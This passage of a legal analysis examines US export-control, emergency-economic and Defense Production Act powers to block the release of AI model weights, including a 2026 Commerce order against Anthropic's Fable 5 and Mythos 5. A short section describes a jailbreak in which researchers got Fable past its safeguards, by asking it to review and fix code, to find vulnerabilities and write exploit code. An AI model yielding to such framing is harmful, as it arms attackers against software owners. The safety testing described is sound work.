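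The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold, according to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. The controls would have covered fewer models each time a developer anywhere published a stronger open-weight model. If the foreign laboratory in the example published first and its model were slightly better, the American laboratory's weights would no longer be controlled under 4E091, even before anyone had uploaded them.

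### What remains of the rule

BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and that the agency promised a formal notice and a replacement.

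By the middle of 2026 BIS had produced neither. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in a legal decision of May 12, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule remained legally in effect, although nobody was enforcing it. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. The law firm Miller & Chevalier likewise reported in its mid-2026 review that BIS had not formally rescinded the rule.

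On GAO's account, classification 4E091 still exists, so the Harvard Law Review essay goes too far in treating it as having disappeared with the rule. BIS could try to resume enforcement by instructing its staff to do so. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. That might weaken a developer's claim to rely on the announcement, though a court could still think it unfair to penalise a company for doing what BIS had publicly said it would tolerate.

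Reviving 4E091 would not by itself let the government stop publication. If the American laboratory's model passed the threshold and was stronger than any open model, BIS could require a licence before the laboratory sent a private copy to a foreign partner, but the exemption in 4E091 would still protect publication. To restrict publication, BIS would have to remove that exemption and add weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, which in the August 2026 text covered only encryption and firearms.

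The White House has since set up a review process for advanced models, but it is voluntary and not a substitute for an export rule. When the administration finalised the process in August 2026, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that it apparently did not cover open-weight models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models it covered.

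### Interim controls on emerging technology

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) contains another power that might seem to suit an emergency. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code directs the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and Commerce to control their export. Commerce can use regulations or "interim controls", such as telling a person that they now need a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce cited this provision in its June letter to Anthropic.

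Interim controls let Commerce act before it has written a permanent entry for the Control List. But the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process in the same section of the law, which includes a period for public comment. Cremean writes that the government has flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology but has been slow to put AI controls on the list. Officials might argue that flagging AI was enough to identify it. The laboratory would reply that naming a field as broad as artificial intelligence does not identify a technology, let alone one company's model.

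Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control materials that IEEPA protects, including informational materials, so the laboratory could use that exemption here even though the rest of ECRA does not contain it. Section 4817 does not repeal the EAR's exclusion for published material either. An agency has to follow its own regulations until it amends them, and a letter imposing an interim control would be issued under the EAR, so the exclusion would still apply.

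When the government identifies a technology for control, it must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. Cremean thinks that many controls on AI software would fail this test because they would be ineffective, and that agencies have held back from imposing them for that reason.

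A control on one unreleased model is easier to justify than a control on AI software in general. Only the laboratory holds the file, so delaying publication by three weeks would keep it from foreign users for that time, and other American developers could carry on with their work. But if BIS cannot also stop the foreign laboratory's simultaneous release, the American laboratory will argue that foreign users can get elsewhere whatever the control denies them.

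## The 2026 order against Anthropic and the review system that followed

Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It concerned models that never left the company's servers, so the case is only partly applicable to a laboratory about to publish its weights.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company switched off both models for all customers the same day.

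Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends under Part 744 of the EAR. That part sets licence requirements based on who will use an item and for what purpose. A requirement imposed by such a letter binds the company immediately, without a published rule or public comment. The company can apply for the licence, abandon the transaction or go to court.

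Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce's letters to chip exporters concern particular Chinese customers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and that public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which the essay calls unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits easily. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds the choice odd, because the letter also covered people from everywhere else and identified no military-intelligence use for the models. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, authorizes interim controls on emerging technology. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans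 in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and whether open-weight models that were still available had the same abilities.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, which Rozenshtein relays, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

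Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried other models, many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5.

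Both sides therefore accept that somebody got past the safeguards and that Fable wrote exploit code, but they disagree about whether this gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its comparison, but it named the models and described the task, whereas the government published no evidence. A judge would have had to weigh a detailed denial against an unsupported national security claim. Officials would be in a better position in the 72-hour example, because there the laboratory's own tests show the danger.

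### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order after two weeks of daily talks. In a letter of June 26 to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, he wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the partners, whose foreign employees were also allowed to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

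Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. He did not say what standard Fable had failed on June 12 and met on June 30.

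### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that Anthropic's customers never received the technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. A person who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Anthropic sent answers to customers abroad but did not send them the model.

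Commerce could reply that giving access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because a rival can use distillation to train its own model on the answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not count as a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation should not count as a release of the model.

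Rozenshtein suggests another theory the government could use. Technology under the EAR includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped somebody build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be controlled technology. This theory avoids the release problem because the customer clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick required a licence for the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

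The letter's legal basis was stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handled the weights directly. Rozenshtein notes, however, that some of them might have been the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

### What applies to published weights

Most of this objection no longer applies when a laboratory publishes its weights, because everyone who downloads the file receives the model itself. The laboratory would instead rely mainly on the published exclusion, which was of doubtful help to Anthropic.

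Section 744.22 might also serve the government better against a laboratory that publishes its weights than against Anthropic. Anthropic can monitor its customers and close suspicious accounts, but a laboratory that lets anyone download its weights cannot keep them from a foreign intelligence service. The same argument applies to all free software, so officials would have to show what the particular model would do for such a service, which Lutnick did not try to do in June.

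The timing should give the government only limited confidence that it could stop a release of weights. The letter arrived three days after Anthropic released the models, and it still worked because Anthropic could end everyone's access by switching off its servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people would have had three days to copy them. The episode also shows only how fast a company can obey. Officials have not published the date on which they learned of the jailbreak, so outsiders cannot tell how long they took to choose a legal power and write the letter. The House members also asked about this.

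A laboratory that wants to publish model weights would also find it harder to negotiate an end to an order. Anthropic got its models back largely by adding a better filter, but users of an open-weight model can remove any filter. The government might allow the laboratory to share the weights with vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos, or ask it to wait while software companies repair the flaws the model can find. If neither satisfied officials, the pause would become a ban, which is much harder to defend in court.

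### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, sued the US government over the order on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, DC. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*).

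Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that access to a hosted model is not a release, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which the emergency-powers statute protects.

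No judge ruled on any of this, because the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and the company dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and a similar order could easily escape review, since the government can end it by agreement before a court decides. A laboratory that wanted a ruling would have to sue as soon as the letter arrived and refuse to settle.

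### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that seemed to promise a gentler approach. It told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

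Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. This wording seems to cover uploading model weights to Hugging Face. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later actions a stark contradiction of Section 3(c).

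The political conflict may be real, but the legal conflict is smaller. Section 3(c) of the executive order grants no new power, but it doesn't forbid agencies to use the powers Congress has already given them, which another part of the order expressly preserves. The executive order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a laboratory could quote section 3(c) to embarrass the government but not to defeat a BIS letter. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any compulsory preclearance that lacked a plausible basis in a statute, but Commerce at least claimed to have such a basis in June.

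### The request to OpenAI

Later that month the government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

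OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. The company began a limited preview on June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

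Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI met with officials. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Either way, the request delayed general release by about two weeks, and because there was no order, OpenAI had little to challenge.

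### The August review framework

On August 4 officials showed AI companies the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for. The framework is unpublished, but people briefed on the meetings told Axios that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that during the review a developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it.

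The framework also specifies that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, but this wording does not settle what happens before release. On Monday the laboratory's weights are still private, and officials might treat the model as closed until Thursday noon. Officials might also change the framework. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency article that draws on American press reports, adds that exempt models might face review after a leap in ability. It also reports that some people in the industry think it risky to release a model without going through the voluntary process.

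### When pressure without an order is unlawful

Officials may ask a company not to publish something, and may argue, criticise and warn, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they have no power to forbid.

The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The commission could not ban a book itself, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies. The Court held that this was unconstitutional informal censorship, because people do not lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

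In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. In such cases, courts look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

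On these tests the request to OpenAI is a close case. The published accounts describe a polite request with no mention of consequences. But it came less than two weeks after Lutnick's letter threatening Anthropic with criminal penalties, and if Sacks is right, that letter followed a request that Anthropic had turned down. OpenAI had also seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, on a record that the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described as slim. Conner regards the export order as an implicit threat to every developer of advanced models. If it is, an official making a request would not need to state the threat.

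Even so, the laboratory in the example might struggle to win such a case. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would help only if publishing weights counts as speech. Otherwise the laboratory would have to argue that officials had exceeded their statutory powers, and courts generally review an agency's final decisions, not its requests. People who wanted to download the model would find it even harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that social-media users lacked standing to sue over government pressure to remove their posts, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals.

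A company may comply even when it expects to win in court, because a two-week delay costs less than a long lawsuit and large developers need the government's goodwill for other things. Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open-weight models, needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary in the week before officials presented the framework, according to Mitchell. Nvidia would probably delay releasing a model's weights for a few weeks if any of them asked. A small laboratory that sells nothing to the government and needs no licences has less to lose by refusing, and it may believe strongly enough in open publication to upload the file on Thursday anyway.

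## Emergency economic powers and the exemption for informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has no exclusion for published software, and the President can use it without a control list or a new regulation, so it might avoid the main weakness of the export rules. However, it requires a foreign connection, which the American laboratory's file may lack. It also bars the President from restricting the import or export of information, which may protect both laboratories.

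### How the power works

The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, then lets the President regulate, compel or prohibit many kinds of dealings, including the use, transfer, import and export of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Either the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction.

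The President can delegate these powers to a department, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions. The President must report to Congress at once and consult it where possible, but does not need its approval before acting. Violations carry civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and twenty years in prison, according to a federal judge's *Order granting PI* (2025) in a case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

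Under the statute, the President can rely on an existing emergency, as President Trump did in August 2020 when he acted against TikTok under an emergency he had declared fifteen months earlier. Since 2001 the statute has also let the President block dealings in property during an investigation, which resembles the pause that officials want. However, according to Harvard Law Review, OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so the President would probably have to sign an order himself.

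### The foreign link

Even if an American laboratory built the model in the United States, officials could plausibly argue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that the threat comes from the foreign hackers and intelligence services who would use it. In 2015 President Obama used the Act against people who carry out cyberattacks that threaten national security, and against those who materially assist them.

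A foreign interest in the weights is harder to find. Before publication, the weights belong to an American company and are on its own computers. Foreigners may want them, but that does not give them an interest in the weights. Officials would look for an existing connection, such as a foreign partner with rights over the model or a foreign host with a contract to distribute it. A foreign shareholder would be weaker evidence, because owning part of a company is not the same as owning its files.

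The government might also rely on the model's licence. Treasury defines property to include interests that are "present, future, or contingent", and the laboratory has promised that anyone in the world may use its model from Thursday. The government could argue that this promise already gives foreign users a contingent interest in the weights. But that theory would extend IEEPA to almost anything an American company planned to sell or give to foreigners, and since *Loper Bright* a judge need not accept Treasury's interpretation of the statute.

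Officials would also run a risk by stressing that the file is about to go abroad, because IEEPA specifically protects the export of information.

The President could forbid an American host to accept an upload of a foreign laboratory's weights, unless the exemption for informational materials applies. The weights are foreign property, and the host is subject to US jurisdiction.

### What the exemption covers

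Under section 1702(b)(3), the President's authority does not include power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption, which lawyers often call the Berman Amendment, applies to commercial and non-commercial material, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

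Congress added the exemption in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for such materials from Cuba. The original exemption covered publications, films and "other informational materials". In 1994 Congress broadened it by adding the word "information", the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and compact disks and CD-ROMs.

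There are two exceptions, both for exports only. One covers material "otherwise controlled for export" under two sections of an older export statute, though under one of those sections it applies only where the controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 but left IEEPA's references to them in place. The government could argue that controls under the newer Export Control Reform Act now count instead. Even if a court agreed, the government would have to show that the weights are controlled for export, which the exclusion for published material already makes difficult. If it could show that, it could use the export rules and would have little need for IEEPA.

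The other exception covers exports that would involve crimes under the espionage chapter of the federal criminal code. The laboratory in the example holds no classified information, so officials would have to argue that its own research is a defence secret. Neither exception would help them against the foreign laboratory, because both cover only exports and an upload from abroad to an American host is an import.

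### The TikTok and WeChat cases

In 2020 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to ban transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, saying that China might use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. On September 18 Commerce published five prohibitions. One barred American app stores from distributing the app or its "constituent code" from 11:59 p.m. on September 27. The others, which covered services such as internet hosting, were to take effect in November.

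TikTok sued the same day and asked for an injunction on September 23. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it was to begin. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the government argued that it was restricting only transactions between businesses. Nichols answered that the exemption also forbids indirect regulation, and that the ban would stop Americans from exchanging films, photographs and news with people abroad. The government also argued that Congress could not have meant to leave the President unable to stop a foreign adversary from dominating the country's data services. Nichols saw "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute.

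In *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by TikTok users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions on October 30. According to a note by the American Society of International Law, ASIL (2021), she looked beyond the claim about business transactions and considered the ban's effect, which was to stop the app from working as a forum for exchanging informational materials.

Nichols blocked the remaining four prohibitions on December 7, using a narrower test. This second opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), reads IEEPA as forbidding measures that aim to control information but allowing those that merely burden it as a side effect. Nichols drew on *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court let the government stop a businessman from travelling to Cuba to buy political posters, because the travel ban was meant to deprive Cuba of hard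 currency and its effect on the posters was incidental. Nichols determined the aims of the TikTok ban from the President's order and Commerce's internal memorandum, and gave little weight to what government lawyers said later in court.

This test complicates Stout's prediction that measures against services and transactions will fare better than a ban on a model file. Commerce wrote the TikTok prohibitions as limits on services and transactions, but they still failed because of what officials were trying to achieve. Sanctions that punished a foreign laboratory for fraud or chip smuggling might survive even if they made its models harder to publish. In the 72-hour case, however, officials want to keep the weights from spreading, and their memoranda would show that purpose.

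The TikTok rulings were preliminary, so the judges decided only who was likely to win. The government appealed, but President Biden withdrew the order in 2021 before any appeals court ruled.

A parallel order targeted WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked it in September 2020 on First Amendment grounds. *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order* (Goldman, 2020) lists the ruling under a heading that calls the order unconstitutional, but the judge found only serious questions about whether it was. The users who sued had a strong case because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat. People who want to download a new AI model can usually find another, so they would have more trouble showing the same harm.

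Judges have continued to apply the First Amendment to IEEPA orders. The *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in sanctions litigation, describes the ruling in *L.C. v. Trump* on the order against the International Criminal Court. The court found that the order restricts speech based on its content, because it forbids only speech that benefits a sanctioned person. The laboratory could make a similar constitutional argument even if a judge decided that weights fall outside the exemption, but it would have to show that publishing them is speech.

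When TikTok asked for an emergency injunction, it could also show greater harm from delay than a laboratory could. The app was gaining 424,000 American users a day, and Nichols accepted that it could not win back those it lost to rivals during a ban. A laboratory that publishes three weeks late loses much less. If the judge suspends the order and the laboratory uploads its weights, a later ruling for the government could not undo the release. Nichols held that the government suffers no harm when a court stops it from acting unlawfully, but another judge might hesitate to apply that reasoning in such a case.

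### Whether weights are informational materials

The laboratories would first cite the exemption's phrase "any information", and could add CDT's point that weights reflect a vast amount of human writing and images. The exemption applies regardless of format, and it lists CD-ROMs, which carry programs and data as well as pictures and text. Harvard Law Review considers it arguable that both Fable and its outputs qualify, and therefore calls IEEPA an even shakier basis than the export rules for the June order against Anthropic.

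The government would reply that most of the exemption's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, whereas only a computer can use weights. The TikTok cases do not settle whether weights qualify. The ban covered the app's code, but the judges protected the films, photographs and messages that users exchanged through it, and did not hold that the code was itself informational material. A published model also does not carry material between users as TikTok does. Someone who runs it at home produces new text on their own machine, and that text crosses no border.

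Treasury has tried to limit the exemption by regulation. Its Iran sanctions rules deny the exemption to materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and to services that help create or market materials. Nichols thought this went too far, because limiting marketing services might indirectly control the material itself. The finished weights would pass Treasury's test anyway, since they exist in full on Monday. The test would matter more for a contract to train a future model or to customise one for a foreign client.

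Under the same rules, the exemption does not cover exports of software subject to the Export Administration Regulations. This supports the view that software is different from a book or a film. It would also reopen the parties' dispute about the published exclusion.

Government lawyers would warn that if every computer file is information, the President could not use IEEPA to stop anyone from sending dangerous software to a hostile state. That concern is limited because Congress wrote an exception for exports that other laws control. The argument is stronger for imports, which have no such exception. On the laboratories' reading, the President could not use IEEPA to keep out a foreign program built to attack American computers, and a judge might doubt that Congress intended that when it acted to protect magazines and posters. The government could try to distinguish files that inform people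 from files that operate machines, but the exemption contains no such distinction.

The government itself cited the exemption in *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) to argue that a sanctions order did not restrict the plaintiffs' activities. The brief did not discuss software, so it would not bind the government in a case about weights, but the laboratory's lawyers would quote it.

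No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. The wording favours the laboratories, and Congress wanted courts to read it broadly, so a judge could reasonably find that they were likely to win, but a judge who saw the model as a tool for breaking into computers could reasonably find the opposite.

### Code that nobody owns

If people have already copied the weights, the government has a further problem, because IEEPA covers only property.

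Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Users put cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to another account, which makes the money hard to trace. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and in 2022 OFAC put it on the sanctions list. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024) Judge Don Willett held for the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit that OFAC had exceeded its authority. He wrote that property has to be capable of being owned, and that an owner can normally exclude other people from it. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up control of its main programs in 2020, and after that nobody could alter them, remove them or keep anyone from using them. The court also rejected OFAC's argument that the programs were contracts or services.

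This reasoning would not help the American laboratory before it uploads the file. The laboratory has the only copy and decides who may see it, so the file can be owned. The government's difficulty at that stage is finding a foreigner with an interest in the file.

Once uploaded, weights partly resemble the Tornado Cash programs, since their developer cannot recall them or stop strangers from using them. But nobody can delete the Tornado Cash programs from the network they run on, whereas the owner of a disk can erase any copy of a model on it. Willett also accepted that patents and copyrights are property, because someone owns the rights. Many developers claim to keep some rights by publishing weights under a licence with conditions, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. If the foreign laboratory did this, the government could argue that the laboratory still had an interest in every copy, although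 it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. If the laboratory renounced all its rights, the President would have little foreign property to block, so the most open release would be the hardest to restrict under IEEPA.

The decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and judges elsewhere may disagree with it. But a ban on copied weights would go further than OFAC did with Tornado Cash. OFAC told the public they could still interact with Tornado Cash's open-source code, provided they did not use the pools to move money. An order against everyone who held a copy of a model would forbid possession of the code itself. It would also be hard to enforce. The court noted this problem with Tornado Cash, whose programs kept running after OFAC had sanctioned them.

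### The tariff decision

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise the President to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). President Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" imports to tax goods from nearly every country. Chief Justice Roberts observed that IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties, that the government could name no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and that no President had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost half a century.

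The holding does not prevent the President from using IEEPA against a release of weights. The statute expressly allows prohibitions, and an order to stop an upload is one. Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what Presidents may do under it, and forbidding an American host to accept a foreign laboratory's file would probably look similar. He also described the powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which the government might quote against an American laboratory. The government would still have to identify property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

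The Court's reasoning is less helpful to the government. Roberts treated the absence of earlier tariffs under IEEPA as evidence that the statute did not authorize them, and the American laboratory would argue that stopping a domestic company from publishing its own work is just as far from ordinary sanctions as tariffs are. In a part of the opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, he applied the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier.

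Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. The American laboratory could argue to them that the statute requires a foreign interest, and both laboratories could rely on the text of the exemption. Neither argument depends on how important a judge considers AI regulation.

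## The Defense Production Act and other powers over domestic companies

Unlike the export rules and IEEPA, which depend on a foreign connection, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) applies to purely domestic business. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the President could direct American industry for national defence. However, its purpose is to get things made and delivered, while officials in the 72-hour example want to stop model weights from being published.

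### What the Act authorises

The Act's main powers are in Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government regularly uses only the mildest of them, which requires a company to fill the government's "rated" orders before other customers' orders. The Pentagon buys many things this way, including software.

The President can also force a company to accept a contract, and can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, if that seems necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that the government has barely used the power since, although the Trump and Biden administrations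 used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is far less than the penalties under IEEPA. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to disobey, which would be more useful before an upload.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President demand reports and records, inspect property and take sworn testimony. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training runs, protection of weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but section 705 remained. On Monday afternoon, officials could use it to demand the American laboratory's test results and question its engineers. They might also argue that the power to inspect property lets them test the model. But the laboratory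 would not have to delay its release until they had finished.

The original Act also let the President requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so officials cannot use the DPA to seize the weights.

### Whether an allocation order could stop a release

A rated order would do little to stop a release. The Pentagon could buy three weeks of the engineers' time for security testing and require that this work come first, but one employee could still start an upload in a few minutes. The priority power also only puts the government's order ahead of other contracts and orders, so it would not apply to giving a file to the public.

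Officials might instead order the laboratory to sell the government an exclusive licence, which would bar it from giving the weights to anyone else. Commerce's regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied", and this laboratory does not sell exclusive licences. Commerce can override that rule, but a judge would then have to decide whether the DPA lets the government demand something a company does not ordinarily sell. Some agencies think it does, but Baker argues that Congress should have written such a power clearly if it wanted one.

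The government's best argument is that it can allocate the model to defence for a limited time. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an order could reserve the weights for three weeks for the Pentagon and companies repairing the software flaws the model can find. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to refrain from an activity, stop making a product or divert it to another use. In a recent precedent, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in April 2020 to forbid exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval, so that American hospitals could have them.

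But those masks were scarce, and each one sent abroad left fewer for American hospitals. Weights are different, because the Pentagon can have a perfect copy even if everyone else has one too. This difference matters legally because the President may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two findings. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and it must be impossible to meet defence needs otherwise without significantly dislocating normal distribution in that market. The Commerce Department's regulations also reserve allocation mainly for cases in which rated orders cannot secure enough supply.

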